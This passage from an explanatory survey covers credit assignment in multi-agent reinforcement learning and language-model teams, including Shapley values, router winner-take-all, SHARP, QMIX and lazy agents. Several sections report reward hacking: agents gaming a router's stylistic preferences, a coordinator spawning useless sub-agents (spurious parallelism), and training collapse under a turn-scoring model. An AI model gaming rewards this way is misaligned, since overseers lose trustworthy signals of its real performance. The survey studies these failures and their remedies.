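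The Shapley value deals with this by considering smaller groups as well. Lloyd Shapley, who also introduced the Markov game, described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate it, let the agents join one at a time in every possible order, note how much each adds on arrival, and take the average:

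| Order of arrival | Unlocker adds | Carrier 1 adds | Carrier 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocker, carrier 1, carrier 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Unlocker, carrier 2, carrier 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Carrier 1, unlocker, carrier 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrier 1, carrier 2, unlocker | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrier 2, unlocker, carrier 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrier 2, carrier 1, unlocker | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4** | **1** | **1** |

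For a set *N* of *n* agents, where *v*(*C*) is what a group *C* achieves by itself, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The shares always add up to the value of the whole group. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) notes that agents that contribute nothing get nothing, and agents with equal contributions get equal shares. The full calculation requires evaluating every possible group of agents, which means 1,023 groups for ten agents and more than a billion for thirty. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes this calculation as often prohibitive. Designers can instead sample a few orders in which agents join, but with language models each evaluation may require generating a long text again.

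Dividing a reward fairly can also create a bad incentive. If the robots in zone A join in random order, the first adds 9 to the total, the second 7, the third 5 and so on. With *n* robots in A, each robot's average contribution, which is its Shapley value, is 10 − *n*. Each robot in A already collects this amount, so rewarding the robots with their Shapley values would again send seven of them to A.

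### Several models answer and a router picks one

In many systems of language models, several models answer the same question and a program called a router picks one answer. The user sees only that answer, and only it earns a reward. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) analyse how each model should learn from that reward. Designers could give it to all the models or only to the one whose answer the router picked, which Ben-Gal and Tong call winner-take-all.

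In their example, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Agent 1's contribution is the expected reward with both agents minus the expected reward with agent 2 alone. The displaced reward is the reward agent 2 loses because agent 1 is present.

| Correct answers | Shared reward, on average | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Displaced reward |
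|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Under winner-take-all, agent 1's reward is always the sum of the last two columns. Agent 1 gets 0.8 when both answers are correct, even though it adds nothing, and it receives no penalty for the considerable harm it does when only agent 2 is correct.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this also distorts learning. Let $U_i$ be the reward that agent *i* can expect to earn by being picked. The system's expected reward *J* is the sum of these, so

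$$\nabla_i U_i = \nabla_i J - \nabla_i \sum_{j \neq i} U_j$$

where $\nabla_i$ is the gradient with respect to agent *i*'s weights. Winner-take-all follows the left-hand side exactly. It trains an agent to earn as much as it can by being picked, including at the other agents' expense. An agent could, for instance, learn to write in a style that the router favours without getting more answers right. The robots made the same mistake when they received their own earnings, which also added up to *G*. The distortion disappears if the router ignores what the answers contain, because then no agent can take anything from the others by changing its answer.

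### A quieter signal helped nine agents but not three

Ben-Gal and Tong instead give each agent the shared reward minus a baseline that does not depend on its own answer. By the same argument as for COMA, this leaves the average update unchanged, so the only possible benefit is less noise. They show that the noise has three parts. One remains whatever the baseline is, another grows with the distance from the best possible baseline, and the third comes from estimating the contribution.

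The third part can add more noise than the baseline removes. The system grades only the answers the router picks, so it has to guess the value of the others. One standard estimator corrects its guess when the router picks an answer and divides the correction by the probability of that pick, so a correction to an answer with a 2% chance of being picked is multiplied by fifty. With a learned router, this estimator was 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward early in training and 15.4 times as noisy at the end, when the router had become confident. A version that left the division out of the baseline had 0.66 times the noise of the shared reward early in training and 0.80 times at the end.

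The training experiments used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each agent was a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with its own adapter and instructions, and it solved 51% to 61% of the problems before training. With three agents, no signal was clearly better than the others. Over seven runs, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.4 with the standard estimator and 3.3 with the less noisy version. All four predictions that Ben-Gal and Tong had registered for this experiment failed. The shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the least noisy signal, so there was little to gain from reducing the noise.

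They then trained teams of nine, where each agent's shared reward also depended on the luck of eight others. Three agents in each team stayed untrained. The other six were two sets of three identical copies, and within each set one copy learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from an estimate of its contribution. The copies saw the same problems and outcomes, so a lucky team could not favour one signal. To estimate contribution, they treated an answer as more likely to be correct if more of the other answers to the problem agreed with it.

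| Learning rate | Gain with shared reward | Gain with winner-take-all | Gain with contribution | Collapsed copies (shared / winner / contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0 / 0 / 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0 / 0 / 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4 / 1 / 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6 / 3 / 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6 / 6 / 5 of 6 |

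Gains are in percentage points, and a copy counts as collapsed if it ended more than 5 points below where it started. At the three lowest learning rates, the contribution copy beat the shared-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. It also remained stable at a learning rate twice as high. With each signal at its best learning rate, the contribution copy led by 5.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.

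The evidence that winner-take-all is harmful comes from the proof and from eight small simulated systems in which Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate every gradient. Winner-take-all ended below the shared reward in all eight. The experiment does not show this harm, because the router picked at random, which removes the distortion, and the contribution copy's lead of 21 to 9 over winner-take-all could be chance.

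### Credit for a planner and its workers

In other teams the models divide the work instead of competing. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a training method for a planner that splits a question into subtasks and workers that search the web or run code. One model, Qwen3-8B, plays all the roles with different instructions. The reward for worker *m* has three parts:

$$R_m = 0.9\,R_{\text{acc}} + 0.9\,\big[R_{\text{acc}} - R_{\text{acc}}^{\setminus m}\big] + 0.1\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

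$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{acc}}^{\setminus m}$ is the same score after masking worker *m*'s output, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ measures whether the worker used its tools correctly. Ignoring the tool score, a worker gets 1.8 if the team was right only because of its output, 0.9 if the team would have been right anyway, and −0.9 if its output turned a right answer into a wrong one. The planner's credit is based on the average positive credit of its workers.

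In one of the paper's examples, the question is what percentage of the world's Jews belonged to the largest Jewish group in 1931. A worker found that it was 92%, and the team answered correctly. When the worker's output was masked, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker received full credit.

SHARP is named after the Shapley value, but it makes only one comparison for each worker, which amounts to a difference reward. If two workers find the same fact, both may get zero credit, like the two carriers.

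Averaged over four sets of questions, SHARP scored 32.56. The paper reports this as a gain of 14.05% over other multi-agent methods, but their average includes an untrained team. The most informative comparison is with MATPO, which trains the same kind of planner and workers with a shared reward and scored 30.81. Most of the difference came from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning:

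| Who gets individual credit | Score on MuSiQue |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.00 |
| Planner only | 47.60 |
| Workers only | 48.00 |
| Planner and workers | 50.76 |

The MuSiQue test has only 200 questions, so the full improvement amounts to seven or eight of them. On FRAMES, another of the four sets, the lead over MATPO was 0.19 points.

Individual credit also nearly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, because the team had to produce an extra answer for every masked worker. The trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. The share of workers that did harm fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share that helped rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. More than four-fifths of the workers still made no difference to whether the answer was correct, though some may have been duplicates of useful ones.

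### Limits of rewarding the difference

Designers can reward an agent for the difference it makes only if they can calculate that difference. To do this, they need the reward function, a simulator that they can reset, or a critic that accurately predicts what would have happened otherwise. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) notes that the calculation is simplest when the learning agents are the cars that compete for the road. If the agents control something else, the designers have to estimate what the traffic would have done otherwise.

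Teams that communicate in text can be easier to replay. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) notes that if the recorded text contains everything that determines what happens next, designers can change one action and run the rest again. This doesn't work once an agent has sent an email or changed a live database. Another option, which takes less computation, is to have a separate language model read the conversation and judge each agent's contribution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) includes this approach in its survey. The agents then learn to satisfy the judge, whose assessments may be wrong.

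A difference reward also can't guide a team to its first success, because a team that always scores zero would still score zero without any given agent. *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2025) addresses this by measuring which parts of the environment each action tends to change. Agents get extra rewards for reaching new situations in the parts they can influence. When pressing a button leads to a reward, the credit goes to the agent that pressed it rather than to one that was walking around elsewhere. The method solved some tasks in which the alternatives learned nothing, but designers have to tune the threshold for what counts as influence.

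A difference reward can still leave a group stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who are both hunting hares keep hunting them under a difference reward, just as they do under a shared reward, because the total reward falls if only one of them switches to the stag.

Finally, if *G* is badly chosen, precise credit only makes the agents better at pursuing it. In another of SHARP's examples, the team was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. With that report masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which the scoring counted as correct, so the paper lists the worker as harmful.

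## Learning each agent's share of the team's value

Value decomposition needs only the team's reward. The training algorithm learns one value estimate per agent, and these estimates combine to give the value for the whole team. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own estimate. By contrast, rewarding an agent for the difference it makes requires designers to work out what the team would have achieved without it.

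The 2017 paper that introduced the method also described lazy agents, which learn to contribute little because their teammates produce the reward. Researchers have since found the same problem in teams of language models.

### When separate choices make the best joint choice

Let $Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a})$ be the team's expected return after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state *s*. Agent *i*'s own value, $Q_i(o_i,a_i)$, depends only on its action and on what it has observed so far. The agents can safely choose separately if

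$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(o_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_N} Q_N(o_N,a_N)\Big)$$

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls it individual-global-max when the agents' individual best actions together form the team's best joint action.

The condition also makes training computationally feasible. Q-learning needs the value of the best next joint action at every update. If the condition holds for ten agents with five actions each, the algorithm can find that action by comparing 50 individual values instead of millions of joint ones.

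### Adding the values

The simplest way to guarantee the condition is to add the individual values, as Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) did in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(o_i,a_i)$$

This method is called VDN. The algorithm adjusts all the agents' values to reduce the squared error between their sum and a target. The target is the team's reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. If the target is 10 and two agents' values are 3 and 4, the sum is 3 too low, so the algorithm raises both values. It can divide credit between the agents because each value depends on one agent's observations, but this happens only over many steps. The agent carrying an item can learn to predict the reward for delivering it, but a teammate that cannot see the item has little to base a prediction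 on.

Sunehag and colleagues trained agents on Fetch, a task in which two agents collect items in a maze and the team earns 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. After training, each agent's value mostly rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although both agents had received the same reward.

A sum is exact only if changing one agent's action changes the total by the same amount whatever the others do. This is not true of the ten robots and two zones. With *k* other robots in zone A, a robot that chooses A instead of B changes the total by 6.5 − 2*k*, which is positive up to *k* = 3 and negative from *k* = 4.

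What the robots learn therefore depends on their data. If they all choose zones by coin toss, *k* averages 4.5, so every robot learns that B is better by 2.5. All ten then go to B, and the total is 25. If they start from the best split and rarely try the other zone, each robot learns a higher value for the zone it is already in, and the total stays close to 39.

### Mixing the values

QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *QMIX*, replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

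$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a}) = f_s\big(Q_1(o_1,a_1),\dots,Q_N(o_N,a_N)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The inequality makes the function monotonic, which means raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The team's value is therefore highest when each agent's value is highest, so the condition holds. A small mixing network with non-negative weights calculates $f_s$, and other networks set those weights from the true state *s*. The agents need neither the mixing network nor the true state once training ends.

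A monotonic function can represent an agent's contribution even when its size depends on what teammates do, as long as the agent's ranking of its own actions stays the same. Rashid and colleagues show this with a game in which agent 1 first chooses between a guaranteed team reward of 7 and a second round. In the second round, each agent chooses A or B, and the team gets 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. B is always the better action, but choosing it over A adds 7 to the team's reward if the partner also chooses B and only 1 otherwise.

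If the agents try all the pairs of actions equally often, the best-fitting sum of their individual values gives 6.5 to the pair worth 8, 2.5 to the pairs worth 1 and −1.5 to the pair worth 0. The second round then looks worse than the certain 7. In the experiment, agents trained with VDN took the 7, while agents trained with QMIX, which estimated the second round correctly, got the 8.

QMIX was also the strongest method overall in six StarCraft II battles, with 20 training runs each. Its biggest lead over VDN came in battles with several types of unit. QMIX learned to block enemy melee fighters with its own while its long-range units fired from behind. VDN did as well as QMIX with eight identical marines, where attacking the nearest enemy was enough.

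### A game with costly near misses

Both methods run into trouble when an agent's best action depends on what its partner is doing at the same moment. Son and colleagues use this game, where both agents receive the reward shown:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is (A, A), which gives 8. But if the partner chooses uniformly at random, A yields (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3 on average, while B and C each yield −4. The best-fitting sum of the agents' individual values therefore assigns −6.2 to (A, A), −4.9 to pairs with one A, and −3.6 to pairs without A. Guided by these values, both agents pick B or C and get 0 instead of 8.

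Action A becomes the better choice only when the partner picks it more than 3/8 of the time. A partner choosing at random picks it 1/3 of the time, and agents that learn to avoid A pick it even less often.

Son and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on 20,000 random steps. VDN's lowest estimate was −5.42, for (A, A). QMIX estimated about −8.1 for all five action pairs that include A and about 0 for the other four. Agents using either method chose the safe payoff of 0.

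It is tempting to conclude that no monotonic function can do better here. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, do say this, and give −12 as the closest monotonic estimate for (A, A). However, the squared errors, added over all nine pairs, show otherwise:

| Monotonic estimate | (A, A) | Pairs with one A | Pairs without A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given in *Weighted QMIX* | −12 | −12 | 0 | 400 |
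| Best fit that ranks A last | −8 | −8 | 0 | 320 |
| Best fit that ranks A first | 8 | −6 | −6 | 288 |

The closest fit ranks A first and would lead both agents to the reward of 8. QMIX's training instead stopped at the best fit that ranks A last, probably because A looks worse on average at the start. The restriction itself would cause the failure if the reward for (A, A) were 6 instead of 8. The best fit would then have an error of 259 with A ranked last and 288 with A ranked first, so even perfect training would lead the agents to the safe actions.

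An inexact fit can be harmless. In the game where two agents succeed only by choosing different actions, the closest monotonic fit assigns a value of 1 to one winning pair of actions and 1/3 to the other three pairs. Those three values are wrong, but the agents still win every time because they choose the pair with the highest value.

### What later methods changed

Weighted QMIX gives more weight to errors on promising joint actions. In its simplest version, the best joint action has a weight of 1 and every other one has a smaller weight α. With a reward of 6 for (A, A) and α = 0.5, the weighted error is 216 when A is ranked last and 144 when A is ranked first, so the fit now leads to the right choice. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a small enough α always leads to the best joint action if the true values are known.

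In practice the true values are unknown, so the method trains another network, with no restriction on its form, to estimate them. This can make performance worse. In one hard StarCraft battle, plain QMIX with extra exploration won some games, while the weighted versions won none until the researchers changed that network's design.

QTRAN, Son and colleagues' own method, also learns an unrestricted estimate, $Q_{\text{joint}}$. It no longer requires the sum of the individual values to match this estimate everywhere, only that

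$$\sum_i Q_i(o_i,a_i) + V(s) \ \ge\ Q_{\text{joint}}(s,\mathbf{a})$$

with equality at the joint action that the agents would choose. *V* corrects for what the individual agents cannot observe. The chosen action has the highest sum, and no other action's joint value exceeds its own sum, so no other action can be better. In the three-by-three game, QTRAN gave a sum of 8.00 to (A, A) and 6.13 to (A, B). The second figure is about 18 too high, but this does no harm because it is still below 8.

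QTRAN enforces these conditions only through penalties during training, so they may not hold exactly. Son and colleagues tested it on predators that earned 1 point for catching prey together and lost points if one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. One version of QTRAN learned to hunt in every setting, but the other never earned a positive reward in the hardest one. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer methods often outperform QTRAN.

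Removing the restriction does not guarantee success either. In a similar hunt with eight predators, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues found that both weighted versions of QMIX succeeded faster than QTRAN, while QPLEX, which can represent any joint values, failed.

### How a shared reward produces lazy agents

Sunehag and colleagues first noticed laziness when they trained one central learner to control two agents, and one agent did the work while the other did almost nothing. Once the first agent had learned something useful, the second agent's random attempts got in its way and lowered the team's reward, so training discouraged those attempts.

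They illustrate this with a two-player football team rewarded for goals. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting, which is sensible in the short term but means that its shooting never improves.

A lazy agent in this sense receives the same reward as its teammates, so it does not gain when the team loses, unlike a selfish free-rider, which saves itself effort and leaves the burden to others.

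Value decomposition reduced the lazy-agent problem but did not eliminate it. Sunehag and colleagues compared nine designs on seven two-agent tasks, with ten runs each, and value decomposition clearly beat both independent learners and central control. But in Fetch with a single narrow corridor, agents with separate networks still became lazy. Sharing one network helped, because whatever one agent learned was immediately available to the other. Also giving the shared network each agent's index led to perfect play. Sharing worked less well in a task where one agent's rewards were ten times the other's.

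### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

One agent in a team of language models became lazy even though the agents shared a network. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, an existing system in which a planner and a reasoner take turns to solve mathematics problems. Both run the same model with different instructions, and both learn from whether the final answer is correct. During training, the reasoner increasingly left its turns blank or repeated what the planner had written.

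In one example, the agents had to find the number of ways to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE". The planner did the whole calculation but missed the second E, and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank and then submitted 2,520. In a team trained with the researchers' remedy, the reasoner counted the letters itself and found the correct answer, 7!/(2!·2!) = 1,260.

To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to everything the agent had written in one turn and compared the model's probabilities for the next turn with and without the block. If these barely changed, the turn had little influence. Both agents had considerable influence before training, but the reasoner's fell far behind the planner's afterwards. Instructions that forbade empty answers partly closed the gap. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the score was 75.0 before training, 74.4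 after it and 75.6 with the extra instructions.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides each conversation's update by its number of turns. A correct answer reached in two turns therefore gets twice as large an update per turn as one reached in four. Conversations with a lazy agent were shorter early in training, so the formula favoured laziness when they succeeded. They also state that short failures receive a smaller penalty, but dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty larger, so their explanation works only for successful conversations.

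Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, has three parts:

- It no longer divides the update by the number of turns.
- It rewards influential turns. The algorithm removes a turn from the history, measures how the probability of the next turn changes, and averages the result over turns with nearly the same meaning.
- It lets the reasoner discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if ignoring the old work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

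The table gives average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems, for three sizes of the model Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Untrained pair | One trained agent | Pair trained with ReMA | Pair trained with Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.63 | 45.70 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 50.24 | 55.08 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 55.41 | 58.05 | 57.24 | 62.49 |

The pair trained with ReMA did worse than a single trained agent at every size, and Dr. MAMR reversed this. Some of the test sets are tiny, however. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement from 13.33% to 20.00% is two more correct answers out of 30. Unlike the ReMA pair, the model also received extra training on examples of restarts.

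Tests that left out one part at a time suggest that all three helped. On OlympiadBench, the full method scored 52.34 with the 7-billion-parameter model. The score fell to 50.58 without restarts, 47.85 with the division by turns restored, and 45.31 without the reward for influence.

A confident mistake also changes what follows, so influence alone doesn't measure usefulness, and the reward still has to include the final answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried having a separate model score every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking.

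### Training a coordinator in Kimi K2.5

A coordinator can also be lazy by never using its team. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with a feature called Agent Swarm. A coordinator splits a task into parts and creates sub-agents, up to 100 according to Moonshot, that work on them at the same time. Training updates only the coordinator and leaves the sub-agents frozen, so a change in the result is easier to attribute to the coordinator's decisions.

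An untrained coordinator splits tasks badly, and its sub-agents return little of use. Working alone then earns more reward, so it delegates less and never gets enough practice to improve. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. The reward counters it with an extra term:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of the final result, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the coordinator for creating sub-agents. On its own, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ would encourage reward hacking, because the coordinator could earn it by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Kimi's announcement of the model calls this spurious parallelism. $r_{\text{finish}}$ counters it by rewarding completed subtasks.

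A coordinator could still hand out trivial subtasks. To prevent this, training gradually reduces both extra terms to zero, until only the final result counts, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*.

Moonshot measures the length of the work by its critical path, which is the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each batch. Suppose the coordinator takes 6 steps and three sub-agents in one batch take 4, 5 and 15. The total work is 30 steps, and the critical path is 6 + 15 = 21. Dividing the sub-agents' work evenly would cut the path to 14. The ratio of total work to critical path can make a wasteful team look efficient. For example, adding a fourth sub-agent that duplicates the 15-step search would leave the path at 21 but raise the ratio from 1.4 to 2.1.

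*SwarmBench* (2026) found a similar gap in practice. Kimi K2.5 kept more sub-agents running at once than any other model tested, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

Freezing the sub-agents also prevents them from learning to work with the coordinator. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, trained both together. A separate language model judged each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label determined whether the sub-agent learned from the team's result:

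| Report | Team did better than its average | Team did worse than its average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Reinforce | No update |
| Neutral | Reinforce | Discourage |
| Harmful | No update | Discourage |

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, accuracy was 2.49 percentage points higher than when every agent learned from the team's result. The critical path was also 24.5% shorter, although the reward did not include speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports save the coordinator from repeating searches.

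The method does not account for laziness. It treats an inconclusive report as neutral, so a sub-agent that contributes nothing still gets full credit whenever its team succeeds.

### Finding a lazy member

No single sign proves that an agent is lazy, because a useful agent can sometimes look idle.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, copied or restated output | The task was already solved | Check whether it also happens on tasks the team fails |
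| *G* stays the same when a default action replaces the agent's | A teammate can do the same job | Replace both agents at once |
| Its influence on teammates falls during training | It has learned to speak only when needed | Measure influence separately on tasks that need its skill |
| The team does no better than one agent | The tasks do not need a team | Try tasks that one agent cannot complete |

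Replacing the agent's actions is the most direct test of its contribution, but detecting a small contribution takes many trials. If a team succeeds about half the time, comparing its success rates on two separate sets of 200 tasks gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for the difference. Running both versions of the team on the same tasks usually reduces this error.

Designers can also test an agent's skill by putting it in situations where its teammates cannot do the work. A goalkeeper that rarely touches the ball can still pass by saving shots when they come, but a lazy agent fails because it stopped practising. Repeating the test on copies of the team saved during training shows when the agent stopped improving and whether a teammate had just become good enough to do the work alone.

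## Letting roles form and checking that they help

A role is a lasting difference in what an agent does for the group, such as keeping goal. Designers can assign roles in advance, but learning agents often develop them by themselves, even when they start out identical.

### How identical learners grow apart

Two robots each choose between two sorting stations, A and B. The first robot at a station sorts 10 parcels an hour. A second robot there adds only 4, because the two get in each other's way. Both robots receive the hourly total as a shared reward, which is 20 if they split up and 14 if they choose the same station.

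Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that robots 1 and 2 choose A. The expected total is

$$J = 14 + 6\,[\,p(1-q) + (1-p)q\,]$$

Its slope is 6(1 − 2*q*) with respect to *p* and 6(1 − 2*p*) with respect to *q*. As in the game where two agents had to choose different actions, these slopes widen any chance difference between the robots. Suppose a few lucky hours at A nudge robot 1 up to 0.54. If each training step then moves each probability by 1/24 of its slope, the robots separate:

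| Training step | Robot 1 chooses A | Robot 2 chooses A | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 17.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 17.01 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 17.02 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 17.12 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 17.62 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.00 |

Each robot's shift gives the other more reason to move the opposite way, so the gap between them soon grows by about half at every step.

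This depends on diminishing returns. If the parcels were heavy and a second robot added 16 instead of 4, the slopes would change sign, and the same lucky start would lead both robots to A. If a second robot added exactly 10, both slopes would be zero and nothing would push the robots apart or together.

Practice can strengthen a difference too. A robot that has spent more time at A may sort faster there, which gives it another reason to stay. But practice alone does not divide the work, because both robots may practise at the same station. Practice can also make roles hard to undo, since neither robot learns the other's job.

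Agents can start to differ because of random network weights, luck in exploration or different starting positions. Agents that share one network also need an index or different observations to behave differently. Agents built on frozen language models can diverge because they have read and done different things.

### Learned role variables

Designers can make it easier for roles to form by building them into the network. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) represents an agent's role as three numbers, written $\rho_i$. One network takes the agent's current observation and outputs a normal distribution for each number, and the algorithm samples the role from these distributions. Another network turns the role into weights the agent uses to estimate the value of its actions. Agents with similar roles therefore have similar policies and learn from each other's experience.

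The training objective adds two terms to the usual Q-learning error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{TD} + \lambda_I \mathcal{L}_I + \lambda_D \mathcal{L}_D$$

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\rho_i \mid o_i)\,\|\,q(\rho_i \mid \tau_i, o_i)\big)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert D\rVert_F - \sum_{i\neq j}\min\{\,q(\rho_i \mid \tau_j, o_j) + d(\tau_i,\tau_j),\ U\,\}\Big]$$

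Here $\tau_i$ is the agent's history of observations and actions. $\mathcal{L}_I$ compares the role given by the current observation with the role predicted from the history. It is zero when the two match, so it discourages roles that change rapidly from one moment to the next.

$\mathcal{L}_D$ encourages specialisation. Another network, *d*, rates how dissimilar two agents' histories are, and *D* is the table of these ratings. For each pair, the loss falls, up to a cap *U*, if agent *j*'s history fits agent *i*'s role or if *d* rates the two histories as dissimilar. The term $\lVert D\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared ratings, increases the loss when ratings are high. Each pair should therefore end up with either similar roles or clearly different behaviour.

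Wang and colleagues tested the method in StarCraft II battles with five random seeds. It beat QMIX, including a version with about as many weights as its own. In one battle, the team had seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac, which heals the others. The roles were random at the start of training. By 6 million steps the Medivac's role had separated from the rest, and the team began to win. The roles of the Marines and Marauders then separated as well, and the team won more often.

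Without the two extra terms, the team never won this battle, so role variables alone were not enough. The specialisation term mattered more than $\mathcal{L}_I$, which mainly made training steadier. However, the units in this battle had different abilities, so they were not identical learners.

In a battle with ten identical Marines, the roles depended on position at first and later also on health. The healthiest Marines moved forward to draw fire while the injured ones fell back. These roles changed within a single battle, so they were more like temporary jobs than lasting specialisms.

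### A reward for being recognisable

Another approach is to reward agents for behaving in ways that reveal which agent they are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the mutual information between an agent's identity and its history:

$$I(\tau; id) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\tau \mid id)}{p(\tau)}\right]$$

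Suppose that in a one-step task, agent 1 always turns left and agent 2 always turns right. A left turn has probability 1 for agent 1 but ½ for an agent picked at random, so it scores log(1/½) = log 2, or about 0.69. If both agents turn left half the time, a turn gives no information about which agent made it and scores log 1 = 0.

The agents would score just as well if the direction made no difference to the task. Li and colleagues therefore make it costly to differ. Each agent's action value is the sum of a part that all the agents share and a part of its own, $Q_i = Q^S + Q_i^I$, and training minimises

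$$\Big[r + \beta r^I + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{\text{tot}}(s',\mathbf{a}') - Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf{a})\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lvert Q_i^I \rvert$$

The bonus $r^I$ estimates how much an agent's action and next observation reveal about its identity. The last term pushes the agents back towards the shared values wherever differing from them brings no benefit.

In a test game, four agents started in a central room and collected dots from four outer rooms. They learned to take one room each. Their individual values had the most influence in the central room and on the paths, where they had to go different ways. Inside the outer rooms, where they all had to search for dots, they relied more on the shared values.

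In a StarCraft battle between six friendly units and 24 enemies, one friendly unit learned to lure most of the enemies away. It died, but it gave its teammates time to defeat the remaining enemies a few at a time. An agent rewarded only for its own survival would have had little reason to take on this role.

When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for differing, performance in this battle fell to about the level of QPLEX, the method they had built on. The full method brought no clear gain in two other battles, which they suggest called for uniform behaviour.

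### Measuring and setting the difference

Rewarding difference changes what the agents are trying to achieve. Designers can instead fix how far the policies differ and leave the reward alone, but they need a way to measure the difference. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, define it as the average distance between two agents' action distributions:

$$\text{SND} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)\,|O|}\sum_{i<j}\ \sum_{o \in O} W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big)$$

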